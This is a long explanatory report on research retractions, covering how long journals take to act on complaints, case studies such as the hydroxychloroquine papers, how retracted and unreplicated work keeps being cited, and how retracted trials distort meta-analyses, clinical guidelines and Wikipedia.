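Joëts and Mignon found mostly insignificant differences between fields after allowing for other factors. The kind of research may matter more. In the tumour study, the median time to retraction was 1,025 days for laboratory papers and 420 for clinical ones. Papers with ten or more authors took 1,211 days, compared with 560 for those with up to three, perhaps because more people have to agree.

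Comparisons of retraction times between countries can mislead. In the tumour study, the median time to retraction was 805 days for papers with a first author in China, 449 for India and 3,416.5 for the United States. This is probably because the American retractions include more old papers, while many of the Chinese ones are recent paper-mill products, rather than because American journals and universities are that much slower. After adjusting for publication year and type of fault, Joëts and Mignon still found that papers from Eastern Europe took 51% longer to retract than those from Central America, their comparison group, and papers from South America took 29% less time. Central America supplied only 0.7% of the papers, so it is an unreliable baseline.

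Studies also disagree on whether retraction time is related to a journal's impact factor (average citations per recent article). Tumour papers took longer to retract in journals with an impact factor of five or more than in those at three or below, but the veterinary study found no relation. In that study, the median time to retraction was 789.5 days at society journals run through a commercial publisher, compared with 243.5 days at journals that belonged to commercial publishers. The society and the publisher sharing responsibility may slow the decision.

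Joëts and Mignon also conclude that subscription journals retract papers 29% faster than open-access ones, but they probably misread the data. They count only 841 papers as coming from subscription journals, far too few for a sample that begins in 1923. Oppenlaender takes the paywall entry in the same database to describe the retraction notice rather than the journal, and finds that 2.4% of notices are behind a paywall. The 29% figure may therefore not measure a difference between subscription and open-access journals.

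### The time before and after the first complaint

Measuring how long a journal takes to act, separately from how long an error takes to find, requires a record of when someone complained. Andrew Grey, Alison Avenell and Mark Bolland have one because they made the complaints themselves. From 2013 to 2020 they wrote to publishers and universities about 292 papers by the bone researchers Yoshihiro Sato and Jun Iwamoto and their colleagues. Retraction Watch's *‘The notices are utterly unhelpful’* (2021) gives a median of 22 months from notifying a journal to its first notice. A quarter of the papers had a notice within 12 months. Journals became slower after the fabrication was public knowledge, and publishers declined to assess further papers by the pair unless someone raised specific concerns about each one.

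Shivantha and colleagues found that journals had decided only 13% of cases within a year. Their 38-month median includes complaints still pending. In 2023, a UK House of Commons committee recommended that publishers assess a complaint and respond within two months.

Their data also give some idea of how long papers stood before a complaint. Of the 891 papers, 157 dated from 2010 or earlier. The team sent its first email in November 2017, so those papers had been out for about seven years or more before this team reported them, although someone else may have complained earlier. Even an instant decision would have removed only a minority of the delay for these old papers.

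Comparing these results with Oppenlaender's shows how little the time from publication to retraction reveals about a publisher's handling of complaints.

| Publisher | Median months from publication to retraction, Oppenlaender | Median months from complaint to decision, Shivantha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | 18 | 42 |
| Springer | 21 | 25 |
| Taylor & Francis | 25 | 28 |
| Wiley | 31 | 34 |

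At all four publishers, the decision alone appears to take longer than detection and decision together, which would be impossible if both figures covered the same papers. Oppenlaender's figures cover only completed retractions, in all fields, whereas Shivantha and colleagues' estimates cover women's health and allow for cases that are still open. Elsevier has the shortest time in one column and the longest in the other.

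Individual journals differ even more. The *European Journal of Contraception & Reproductive Health Care*, published by Taylor & Francis, decided most of the cases it received, taking a median of 22 months. Elsevier's *Contraception* had resolved none of its 11 cases.

### From complaint to notice

A journal that receives a complaint must first acknowledge it and decide whether to investigate. In *A randomised investigation of journal responses to academic and journalist enquiry*, researchers had either academics or a journalist ask 12 journals about 23 suspect trial reports. Ten journals replied, a median of 21 days after the first email, but only three did so without a reminder. The journalist did not get faster replies than the academics. None of the ten journals wrote again within five months of replying.

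The editor then asks the authors for an explanation and usually their data. If they don't answer by the deadline, according to *Research Misconduct and Medical Journals*, the editor sends another query, may write to every author, and may turn to the research integrity officer at their institution, if it has one. Few journals have the staff or data access to investigate on their own.

A university can inspect laboratory records and interview people, but its inquiry can take years, and it has an interest in protecting its reputation. By April 2023, according to *Ten Years later*, the four institutions in the Sato and Iwamoto case had each assessed between 14% and 61% of the papers Grey and colleagues had linked to them. For 30% of the group's papers, neither the publisher nor an institution had made any assessment.

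Retraction Watch's *Anatomy of a retraction* (2025) uses emails from a public records request to trace two 2005 papers from the University of Dundee. The six years after a researcher reported concerns about the *Biochemical Journal* paper divide up as follows.

| Step | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary university inquiry | April 2018 to January 2019 | 9 |
| Wait for a panel from the funder, the Medical Research Council, to begin work | January 2019 to July 2021 | 30 |
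| Panel's investigation | July 2021 to December 2022 | 17 |
| Wait until the university sent the findings to the journals | December 2022 to June 2023 | 6 |
| Journal's handling, including an author's appeal | June 2023 to July 2024 | 13 |

The journal had the findings for only 13 of the 75 months. The longest step was the wait for the panel, which overlapped with the pandemic. The starting date is less certain than the other dates because the researcher recalled PubPeer comments from April 2018, but Retraction Watch found none on either paper from before 2024. The university may have discovered the faults itself during its inquiry.

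Institutions spend much of an investigation establishing who did what. A working group of journal editors and integrity officers, described in *Research Misconduct and Medical Journals*, recommended judging the accuracy of the data separately from anyone's guilt, and Grey, Avenell and Bolland argue for the same. This separation makes sense because readers need to know whether they can trust a result long before anyone knows who falsified it.

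Legal caution can add time even when the evidence is clear. Bishop points out that publishers fear lawsuits from angry authors and damage to their own reputations, and must also follow due process. This delay is hard to measure because publishers rarely disclose legal advice. In the Dundee case, the *Biochemical Journal*'s publisher blamed the delay on poor communication, staff changes, and an author's objections to the investigation and to the notice's wording, which didn't change in the end.

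Journals can take months or years to publish a notice after an investigation ends. Grey, Avenell and Bolland found cases in which more than 11 months passed between the decision to retract and the notice. One university reported its findings to *Science Signaling* in August 2018, but the editor didn't contact the author about correcting the record until July 2021, and the notice appeared that November. Retraction Watch's *‘My egregious delay’* (2022) reports that the university had found no evidence of fraud and that the editor had wanted to give the authors a chance to correct the paper. *PLOS ONE* took three years to act on another university's request, according to Retraction Watch's *The waiting game* (2018). The journal followed up on the case in 2018, the year it announced an in-house ethics team, and published the retraction that September.

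Journals can retract papers within months of a misconduct finding. Retraction Watch's *The retraction countdown* (2017) reports that after the University of Cologne found misconduct by one of its researchers in September 2016, journals retracted the remaining papers within three to nine months. The University of Maryland wrote to 11 journals about 26 papers by another researcher, mostly in August and September 2016. Three of the journals acted within four to six months, while three others had done nothing after eight, according to Retraction Watch (2017). The journals had all heard from the same university about the same researcher, so the difference in speed is probably due largely to the journals themselves.

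An expression of concern could warn readers before a paper is retracted, but journals seldom use one. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* found that 40 of 887 retracted papers had an earlier correction or expression of concern. Those 40 were retracted a median of 8.9 months after that notice.

### Two papers on hydroxychloroquine

Journals can take very different amounts of time to decide on a retraction even when critics find the faults quickly, as happened with two papers about the same drug. On 22 May 2020, *The Lancet* published an analysis of hospital records that linked hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug then in use against Covid-19, to a higher risk of death. The World Health Organization paused its own trial of the drug. The records came from Surgisphere, a company whose founder co-wrote the paper.

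Six days after a paper on hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine as COVID-19 treatments was published, 146 researchers published an open letter about it. The journal first issued a correction, on 30 May 2020, that left the findings unchanged. James Watson, a statistician who signed the letter, told The BMJ that the correction dealt with only one of their ten concerns. Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel, three of the paper's four authors, then arranged an independent review, but the reviewers withdrew after Surgisphere refused to hand over the full dataset, citing its agreements with clients. In *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* (2020), the three wrote that they could no longer vouch for the data and asked for the paper to be retracted. The notice is dated 5 June, 14 days after the paper was published and eight days after the letter.

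One slow case began on 20 March 2020, when the *International Journal of Antimicrobial Agents* published a French study of 36 patients that suggested hydroxychloroquine helped to clear the coronavirus. In April, the society that co-publishes the journal said the paper fell short of its standards. By July, a reviewer it had commissioned had listed ten serious problems and called the paper "fully irresponsible". The society still decided not to retract it, saying it preferred an open scientific debate (Retraction Watch, *French hydroxychloroquine study has "major methodological shortcomings"*, 2020). One of the authors was the journal's editor-in-chief, though an associate editor had handled the paper.

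The journal retracted the hydroxychloroquine paper on 17 December 2024, almost four years and nine months after publication, according to Science Chronicle's *Journal finally retracts the discredited hydroxychloroquine paper* (2025). Detecting the paper's problems had taken a few weeks at most, so nearly all of that time was spent deciding whether to retract it.

*The Lancet* had an easier decision. Its authors wanted the retraction, and because nobody could verify the data, the journal could retract the paper without proving that anyone had invented them. The French authors defended their work, and the early criticism was about methods, which journals often leave to debate. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Hydroxychloroquine contre le Covid* reports that Elsevier's eventual notice cited research ethics and concerns that three of the authors had raised about the methods and conclusions.

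## Citations that continue after a retraction

Many papers are still cited after they are retracted. Thornhill (2026), in *Retracted, but still cited*, matched the Retraction Watch database with OpenCitations, a free citation index, and found 979,533 citations to retracted papers. Of those with a usable date, 323,756 (33.4%) came after the retraction, by a median of 614 days.

Thornhill's late citations went to 36,309 papers, but two-thirds of those papers received five or fewer, and the median was three. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) took a random sample of 400 retracted papers and found 397 of them in OpenAlex, another open index. Just over half (212) were cited at least once by a work published a year or more after the retraction. The median was one such citation per paper, but a single paper received 637 of the 2,210, which raised the mean to 5.6.

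Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, found that about one in 200 biomedical papers published from 2000 to 2023 cited a paper that had been retracted in an earlier year. The rate was practically the same whether or not the US National Institutes of Health had funded the work.

### Which citations count as late

Authors who cite a paper a month after its retraction probably submitted their own paper before the notice existed. *Continued use of retracted papers* reports that submission to publication took an average of 120 days at Nature Publishing Group's biomedical journals and 139 days at BioMed Central's. The median at medical journals was 224 days, and the slowest paper took almost three years. A tenth of Thornhill's late citations came within 76 days of the retraction. Most of those authors probably couldn't have known about the retraction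 when they submitted, although they could have rechecked their references before publication.

Researchers deal with this problem by using different rules for what counts as "after". Thornhill applied five of them to the same data.

| Citations counted as "after" | Number | Share of dated citations |
|---|---|---|
| From the calendar year of the retraction onwards | 436,223 | 45.0% |
| After the date of the retraction | 323,756 | 33.4% |
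| After the calendar year of the retraction | 272,082 | 28.1% |
| More than 365 days after the retraction | 207,410 | 21.4% |
| From the second calendar year after the retraction year | 180,885 | 18.7% |

The 365-day rule is probably the best way to isolate citations that authors could have avoided. It keeps 64% of the citations dated after the retraction, so publication delay can explain little more than a third of the total. Rules based on calendar years are less consistent. Hsiao and Schneider start counting in the January after the retraction, so the delay they allow for ranges from a few days for a paper retracted in late December to almost a year for one retracted in early January.

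Retraction Watch describes an analysis that found 401 US patents citing retracted papers. Journals had retracted 195 of the cited papers before the inventors filed, 92 while the patent office was examining the application and 114 after it had granted the patent. Fewer than half of the inventors could have seen the retraction notice before filing.

Other choices also change the count. The Retraction Watch database includes some papers that have only a correction or an expression of concern. Leaving them in would raise Thornhill's total by 36%, to 439,489. One of them, a corrected 2020 protocol for Covid-19 testing, would add 6,379 citations on its own. Eleven of the earlier studies that Thornhill checked use this database, and none mentions removing such records. The citation index also grows, and the count of late citations rose by 21% between the July 2025 and July 2026 releases. An apparent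 increase from one study to the next may therefore not reflect any change in how often authors cite retracted papers.

Even when carefully defined, the share of a paper's citations that come after its retraction doesn't measure the retraction's effect, because it depends on how soon the paper was retracted. A paper retracted within weeks, as many of IEEE's are, would receive nearly all its citations afterwards, even if the notice deterred most readers from citing it.

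### How often citing authors mention the retraction

A citation after a retraction does no harm if the author is warning readers about the paper. To find out how often this happens, Hsiao and Schneider searched open-access biomedical articles for citations to 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed. They found 13,252 sentences or table entries that cited one of the papers after the year of its retraction. They used a computer to search these passages for words such as "retracted", "withdrawn" and "error", search the neighbouring sentences for the first two, and check whether the article also cited the retraction notice. They then read the matches to remove false ones, such as "withdrawal symptoms".

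Only 722 of the 13,252 passages (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Counting each article once per retracted paper, however often it mentions that paper, gives a similar result, 422 of 9,405 (4.5%). The search would miss an author who called a paper fraudulent without using any of the chosen words, so the share of critical citations is probably somewhat higher.

Hsiao and Schneider compared where citations to retracted papers appear, and concluded that authors cite these papers in much the same way before and after retraction. Introductions contained 24% of the citations before retraction and 30% afterwards, while the share in methods sections fell from 7% to 5%. Position is only a rough guide to how a paper is used, but these shifts could reflect a slight move away from building directly on the retracted work.

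Acknowledgement rates vary enormously between papers. *Continued use of retracted papers* also collects the results of earlier studies, some of which appear below.

| Retracted papers | Later citations examined | Share acknowledging the retraction |
|---|---|---|
| 54 papers on a medical imaging method | 559 | 1.1% |
| 265 papers in the MEDLINE database | 4,917 | 4.1% |
| 81 dentistry papers | 685 | 5.4% |
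| 47 radiation oncology papers | 407 | 6.6% |
| 46 psychology papers | 131 | 16.0% |
| 20 papers by Scott Reuben | 267 | 25.8% |
| Two Covid-19 papers | 200 | 47.5% |
| Andrew Wakefield's paper on the MMR vaccine and autism, 2011–2018 | 502 | 71.7% |

Citing works acknowledge a retraction most often when the retracted paper is notorious. *The Lancet* partly retracted Wakefield's paper in 2004 and fully retracted it in 2010. Between 2005 and 2010, 38% of citing works acknowledged the partial retraction, and the rate nearly doubled after the full one. Thornhill counts 1,519 citations to the paper since February 2010. If about 72% of them acknowledged the retraction, over 1,000 did not repeat its claim uncorrected. Ranking retracted papers by their citations after retraction is therefore a poor way to find the most harmful ones.

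Some citations acknowledge a retraction and are still positive about the retracted paper. Of the 131 citations to retracted psychology papers, 119 were positive in tone and 21 acknowledged the retraction, so at least nine did both. In dentistry, 69% of the late citations were positive. Of 214 citations to one retracted Covid-19 paper, 30% were positive, 38% negative and 32% neutral.

A positive or neutral mention may still be trivial, and few studies establish whether the citing authors needed the result. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* tried to check this for 32 late citations, but could confirm only 24 because publishers' websites blocked access to many of the texts. In 15 of the 24, the citing authors relied on the retracted paper's results, and none of the 24 mentioned the retraction. The sample is too small and incomplete to give a general rate.

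Retracted results can also spread to papers that never cite them. In a case study summarised by Hsiao and Schneider, Schneider and colleagues examined 112 papers that cited a fraudulent trial report after its retraction. Only five mentioned the retraction. The team then took 35 papers that described the trial's methods or results and found 161 papers citing those 35. Of the 161, 23 used information from the trial without citing its report, so a search for citations to the report would have missed them.

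### How much a retraction reduces citations

Most papers receive fewer citations as they age, so a decline after a retraction may have nothing to do with the notice. A fair test has to compare retracted papers with similar unretracted ones.

Mohasel Arjomandi compared 11,788 papers retracted between 2000 and 2021 with papers from the same journals and years. In the five years before the year of retraction, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the comparison papers. The ratio fell to 0.66 in the year after the retraction year and 0.47 the year after that. If it would otherwise have stayed at 1.3, retraction cut citations by about half in the first year and by 64% in the second (1 − 0.47 ÷ 1.3).

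Earlier estimates are close to this. *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?* (Coupé and Reed, 2022) cites two studies of biomedical retractions that also used matched controls. Furman and colleagues found a 65% reduction in yearly citations, and Azoulay and colleagues 69%. *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (2016) compared retracted papers with others published in the same journal on the same day and also found significantly fewer citations after retraction.

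Together with the acknowledgement rate, these results give a rough estimate of a retraction's reach, assuming that authors who leave the paper out have heeded the notice. Of every 100 citations a paper would otherwise have received in the second year, about 64 disappear. About two of the remaining 36 (5%) acknowledge the retraction. That leaves 34 uncorrected citations and a reach of about 66%, compared with 5% if measured by the acknowledgement rate alone.

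The true figure may be lower, because some citations disappear for reasons other than someone seeing the notice. Authors often cite their own papers, and Memon, Makovi and AlShebli found that about 46% of authors stopped publishing around the time of a retraction, according to Retraction Watch. Their lost self-citations would look like successful correction in the data.

#### Well-known and little-known papers

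Memon, West and O'Connor (2025), in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, tested whether a retraction works better for a prominent paper. The idea came from a computer model by LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor in which a false finding and news of its retraction both spread from person to person, but the news interests only people who have already heard the finding. More people are therefore ready to pass on the news when the finding is well known.

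Memon and colleagues matched 5,256 papers retracted between 1990 and 2015 with 651,829 control papers. Each control came from the same year, journal and field as the retracted paper, and had the same number of citations up to the year of retraction. The researchers then compared the two groups' citations over the next five years.

Highly cited papers lost more citations than little-cited ones, but they had more to lose, so the proportional loss is a better test. Papers with more than 30 earlier citations lost a significantly larger share than those with one to eight. Papers with nine to 30 fell in between but did not differ significantly from either group. The evidence that retractions are more effective for prominent papers is therefore only suggestive.

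The study counts citations that condemn a paper the same way as citations that rely on it. Since notorious papers attract many citations that acknowledge the retraction, the study may understate how far uncritical use of them fell. But doubts about some prominent papers may have spread before the retraction, and their citations might have declined without it.

In the model, delaying a retraction makes it more effective, because more people know the finding by the time it is retracted. This is a poor reason for a journal to wait, since people keep using the uncorrected finding in the meantime. The data don't clearly support the model's prediction. Memon and colleagues also counted mentions of 3,271 retracted papers in news and social media around the time of retraction. Papers with more citations received more attention, but the time between publication and retraction made no significant difference.

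#### Trials by Zatollah Asemi

In a 2026 preprint, Hugo Studd, Alison Avenell, Andrew Grey and Mark Bolland found that notices on papers had almost no effect on citation rates. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* describes the preprint. They followed citations to 172 clinical trials by the Iranian nutrition researcher Zatollah Asemi, the same trials that critics had reported to journals in 2019. Journals had retracted 23 of the trials, published expressions of concern about 38 and put other notices on 41. The remaining 70 had no notice.

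Citations rose for 45 to 65 months after publication and then fell, and the pattern was similar for trials with and without a notice. The preprint also compares the monthly citations of 151 papers with those of control articles. Retraction Watch's caption describes all 151 as having a notice, but its own breakdown gives 102.

The notices came five years after publication on average, when citations were already near their peak or falling, which makes any further decline harder to detect, especially with only 23 retractions. Jodi Schneider, who was not involved, doubted that results for one author would apply more widely. Studd and colleagues replied that the trials had appeared in 65 journals from 25 publishers, and argued that others should treat the finding as general until evidence shows otherwise.

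Mohasel Arjomandi found a large decline in citations after retraction across more than 11,000 papers, and Furman's and Azoulay's estimates agree. But none of this work covers notices weaker than a retraction, which made up 79 of the 102 notices in Asemi's case. Such notices quite plausibly have very little effect, since some don't appear in PubMed.

#### Warning authors directly

In *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre describe a randomised trial that tested whether personally warning authors who have cited a retracted paper reduces further citations of it. They assigned 7,958 retracted papers to an intervention group and 7,963 to a control group. In early 2024 their software, RetractoBot, sent 246,749 emails to authors who had cited papers in the intervention group. The team waited three months before counting new citations, to allow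 for manuscripts already in press.

A year later, the two groups had practically the same citation rate, with a difference of −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.055 to 0.041). Yet of the 15,667 authors who answered a survey question, 81% hadn't known about any of the retractions in their email until they received it. The true share could be lower, because people who already knew may have been less likely to reply.

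RetractoBot warned people who had already cited the retracted paper, but many of the next year's citations would have come from people who had not cited it before and so received no warning. A warning sent after publication is also too late to change the article that prompted it. The result therefore doesn't mean that authors ignore the warnings they receive.

### Citations after a failed replication

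Many doubtful findings never receive any notice. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to repeat 274 positive findings from papers published between 2009 and 2018. The new studies found a statistically significant result in the original direction for 151 (55%). When a replication fails, the original paper usually stays in the journal unchanged, and readers must find the new result themselves. Coupé and Reed argue that failed replications are a better test of whether science corrects itself than retractions, which journals reserve for extreme faults.

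Much of the early evidence comes from the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, which in 2015 published attempts to repeat 100 experiments. Of these attempts, 36% gave a statistically significant result in the original direction. Coupé and Reed cite two analyses, by Yang and colleagues and by Schafmeister, that found no difference in later citations between the papers that replicated and those that did not. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* followed 98 psychology articles from 2008 whose replications appeared in 2015. A failed replication reduced citations by 5% to 9% compared with a successful one, but the reduction was not statistically significant. A real decline of a few per cent could easily go undetected in a sample of that size.

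With a larger sample of 228 papers that had failed to replicate, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, did find a decline in citations. They estimated that it averaged 14% over a 14-year period after publication and grew with time. Connor told Times Higher Education (*Papers that fail to replicate ‘less likely to be cited’*) that the most plausible reason was that news of a failed replication spreads gradually. If so, studies that followed papers for only a few years would have found little decline.

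*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compared papers from large replication projects in psychology, economics and general science. Those that failed to replicate received about 16 more citations a year than those that succeeded, according to a press release on Newswise. The gap did not change after the replications appeared. The papers that failed were already more popular, so the gap doesn't mean that failing a replication attracts citations. The press release's "153 times more" means 153 additional citations, not 153 times as many.

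Economists appear to react even less. Coupé and Reed began with 204 economics papers that other researchers had tried to replicate, 111 of them unsuccessfully. They looked for control papers with a similar number of citations in each year before the replication, to avoid comparing a paper on the rise with one already in decline. Depending on how close a match they required, they could use between 74 and 142 of the papers. They found no evidence in any of these samples that a failed replication reduced citations.

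In *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2023) studied how replications affect citations, using all 56 comments on earlier papers that the *American Economic Review*, a leading economics journal, published between 2010 and 2020. After the comments appeared, the original papers received an average of 74 citations a year and the comments received seven. They saw no drop in citations to the originals, even where the comment raised serious problems. They judged this from graphs, without a formal statistical test, so they could have missed a modest decline.

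Authors who cite the original paper rarely mention the failed replication. They did so 12% of the time in Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's data, and fewer than 3% of the articles citing the 98 psychology papers also cited the replication. Specialists writing in prominent journals cited criticism somewhat more often. Ankel-Peters and colleagues found 205 references to the criticised papers in the *American Economic Review* and two leading survey journals, and 41 of them (20%) also cited the comment.

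Even the largest of these estimated declines, 14%, is far smaller than the fall of roughly 65% after a retraction. Some difference is reasonable, because a failed replication may reflect chance or a change in the experiment, and a paper can remain useful for its method or question even if one result was wrong. Ankel-Peters and colleagues surveyed the original authors and the comment authors, and found that the two groups often disagreed about whether the original contribution still stood. But this disagreement doesn't excuse leaving the replication out, since an author who thinks the original result survives can cite both studies and explain why.

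Better estimates may come from a much larger database of more than 1,000 replications. In May 2026, *Do Replications Influence the Impact of Original Claims?* presented preliminary work using this database, with matched controls for the studies that failed to replicate. The project behind it, FORRT's *Making Replications Count*, has preregistered the full analysis but has not yet posted final results. It has also registered a randomised trial that will notify people who have posted preprints (papers put online before journal publication) about replications of work they cite. Unlike the people RetractoBot emailed, many of them will still be able to change their manuscripts.

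## Corrections in reviews, guidelines and Wikipedia

Research often reaches doctors and the public second-hand. A systematic review gathers the studies on one question, and many reviews include a meta-analysis, which pools the studies' results into a single estimate. Committees use these reviews to write clinical guidelines. When a journal retracts a trial, someone also has to redo any reviews that used it, and perhaps revise the guidelines based on those reviews.

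### How one trial can reverse a pooled result

The simplest method of pooling gives precise trials more weight. If trial i estimates an effect y_i with standard error s_i, then

$$w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^2}, \qquad \hat{y} = \frac{\sum w_i y_i}{\sum w_i}, \qquad SE = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum w_i}}$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the pooled estimate to 1.96 above it. If the interval excludes zero, the result is statistically significant.

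Suppose four trials, A to D, test whether a drug shortens hospital stays. Someone fabricated trial D and gave it four times as many patients as each of the others, so its standard error is half as large as theirs.

| Trial | Days saved | Standard error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| B | −0.4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| D (fabricated) | 1.0 | 0.25 | 16 |

With all four trials, the drug appears to save 0.53 days (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.90), a statistically significant benefit. Without trial D, which had 57% of the weight, the estimated saving is −0.10 days (−0.67 to 0.47), so the drug has no clear effect.

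Many reviews instead use a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between trials and gives them more equal weights when their results disagree. The common DerSimonian-Laird method gives 0.26 days (−0.46 to 0.98) for the four trials, so trial D still changes the direction of the estimate but no longer makes it significant. A false trial also has less influence when there are more sound ones. With 20 sound trials of the same size as A, B and C, averaging −0.10 days, the simple method would give 0.08 days (−0.12 to 0.28) even with trial D included.

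### Retracted trials in systematic reviews

In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (VITALITY Study I), Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) searched the works citing 1,330 retracted randomised trials for meta-analyses that used the trials' data. They found that 312 of the trials (23.5%) had entered at least one meta-analysis, affecting 847 systematic reviews in all. The team could reproduce 3,902 of the published meta-analyses exactly, and repeated each of these calculations without the retracted trials.

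| Change after removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | 8.4% |
| Statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Both direction and significance | 3.9% |
| Either direction or significance | 20.6% |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% |

These percentages take into account that a single trial or review can supply many related meta-analyses. About four-fifths of the results kept both their direction and their significance.

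In 205 of the 4,095 meta-analyses eligible for the study, journals had retracted every trial, leaving nothing to pool. Xu and colleagues seem to count these as changes in both direction and significance. If so, these 205 could make up most of the 218 meta-analyses in that category. The typical reversal would then be a conclusion that lost all its evidence, rather than one that the remaining trials contradict.

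Removing a sound trial can also change a result's statistical significance, because less data means a wider confidence interval. The study doesn't directly test how much this matters, but it compares trials retracted for problems with their data against trials retracted for other reasons, and reports similar rates of change. However, the figures for trials without data problems, including the confidence intervals, are identical to those for all outcomes that measured a treatment's benefits. One set is probably a copying error, so the comparison is unreliable.

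Small meta-analyses were the most likely to change direction, with odds 2.63 times as high for those with ten studies as for those with 20 or more. Results about harms changed direction more often than results about benefits (11.6% against 8.0%), probably because side effects are rarer and fewer trials report them. A false trial is therefore more likely to mislead doctors about a drug's safety than about whether it works.

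Of the 847 reviews, 324 (38%) appeared after a journal had retracted at least one of the trials they used. Unless a review was already in press at the time of the retraction, its authors could have left the trial out. The other 523 reviews used trials that had not yet been retracted, so only a later correction could fix them. Most of the affected reviews were never corrected.

### Guidelines, policy documents and patents

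Xu and colleagues traced the 218 most seriously affected meta-analyses, which came from 68 reviews, into 157 English-language guideline documents. Of these, 89 were formal clinical guidelines and most of the rest were consensus or position statements. They report an average of almost three guidelines per affected review. Dividing 157 by 68 gives 2.3, but the average could be higher if some guidelines drew on several of the reviews.

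The 157 guidelines didn't necessarily give bad advice, because a guideline may use one result from a review when the retracted trials distorted another. In a 2006 review of drugs for nausea after surgery, 19 trials together suggested that patients had a 36% higher risk of nausea on droperidol than on granisetron. Only three of those trials remain after the retractions, and they show no clear difference. A 2014 guideline from the Society for Ambulatory Anesthesia didn't use that result, but it relied on the review when it called the safety of anti-nausea drugs "well established". Journals have since retracted all eight trials that the review used to compare dizziness on droperidol and on a placebo.

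A 2019 Canadian guideline on unexplained infertility advised against using aromatase inhibitors such as letrozole alone, because they offered no benefit over an older drug, clomiphene. In the review it used, women on letrozole had 0.40 fewer dominant follicles (the ones likely to release an egg), but the difference was not statistically significant. Without one retracted trial, they had 0.20 more, and the difference was significant. The advice may still be right, because the number of follicles matters less to patients than the chance of having a baby. Guideline committees would have to reconsider recommendations one by one to find out how many should change.

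The study also leaves out guidelines that cite a retracted trial directly, guidelines in other languages, and all doubtful trials that journals haven't retracted. There could be many of these unretracted trials, since many complaints about the women's health papers that Shivantha and colleagues reported are still pending.

*Tracing high-profile attention to questionable research* (McIntosh, 2026) analyses nearly 2,000 papers of this more doubtful kind, each with at least one author who gave the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network as an affiliation. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) explains that the network is a scheme for selling authorship, not a real group of scientists. According to *Beyond Retractions* (2026), the network's members cited one another and acknowledged a fake funder, and only some of their papers have been retracted.

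Policy documents cited 57 of the papers (about 3%), clinical guidelines cited 12 (under 1%) and patents cited 480 (about a quarter). McIntosh argues that questionable research is as likely as other research to influence policy and clinical practice. These counts can't establish that without a comparison with similar papers from genuine authors. A paper with sold authorship may also still contain accurate data, and a patent may cite a paper only as background. The 12 papers cited in guidelines deserve checking first, because a mistake there could affect treatment.

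McIntosh traced 278 authors involved in the scheme. More than 90% continued to publish after it became public in 2022, and 23% were linked to a grant.

### Writing to the authors of affected reviews

The critics who reported Yoshihiro Sato and Jun Iwamoto's papers to journals also sought corrections to reviews that had used them. They found 88 systematic reviews and guidelines that had used at least one of 27 retracted trials from the group. They judged that 45 would probably reach different findings without those trials, and that the change would be substantial in 39.

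In September and October 2020, the critics began emailing authors about 86 of these publications. Each email listed the retracted trials and included a copy of the publication with those trials highlighted. The critics chose at random whether to write to the contact author alone or to up to three authors, and whether to copy in the journal's editor. Writing to several authors raised the reply rate from 40% to 63%. Copying in the editor made no detectable difference.

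After a year, only nine of the 86 publications had any public response: three notices, five letters and one retraction of a review. Four of the nine were among the 39 publications with the most serious problems. For five of the nine, the journal had not linked the response to the original publication, so its readers could easily miss it.

The replies give some of the reasons. For 12 publications, the authors or editors saw little or no effect on the findings, although the critics had judged the findings of three of these to be substantially affected. Others thought their publication was too old to revisit, or said they lacked the resources to redo the analysis. For one guideline with more than 1,500 citations, the contact author asked only to be removed from the mailing list.

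The critics emailed every publication's authors at least once, so the trial can't show how many would have acted unprompted, but probably very few would have. A separate search found 148 reviews and guidelines that had used one of 98 trials before it was retracted. Eight had their results corrected, three of them because of the critics' emails. The other five, about 3% of the 148, were corrected unprompted, whereas 10% of the publications in the email trial were corrected. The two sets differ in other ways, but the emails may well have helped.

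Irritation at being contacted doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Of the 482 substantive replies to DeVito and colleagues' much larger batch of RetractoBot emails, 278 were positive about the project. But revising a meta-analysis takes a lot of work, and the authors may have moved on to other projects years ago.

A journal can also act without the authors' consent. PLOS One's *Retraction* (2025) withdrew a meta-analysis of 101 trials on polycystic ovary syndrome, partly because it relied on retracted work in eight of its references. Six of the authors disagreed. Cochrane (2026), a major publisher of systematic reviews, announced new steps for handling trials that journals retract after a review is published.

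### Retracted papers on Wikipedia

Wikipedia should be easier to correct than a published review, because volunteers can edit its pages at any time. To test how quickly they correct citations of retracted papers, Shi and colleagues found 833 such papers cited on 900 pages of the English edition, making 1,181 pairs of a paper and a page. They searched the pages' revision histories up to October 2024 to find when each citation appeared and when, if ever, an editor corrected it.

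The study counted a citation as corrected if editors had removed it or added a visible warning to the article's text. A warning only in the reference list did not count, since casual readers may never look there. A program called RetractionBot automatically marks retracted papers in the references, so some citations that the study treats as uncorrected have a warning that careful readers can find.

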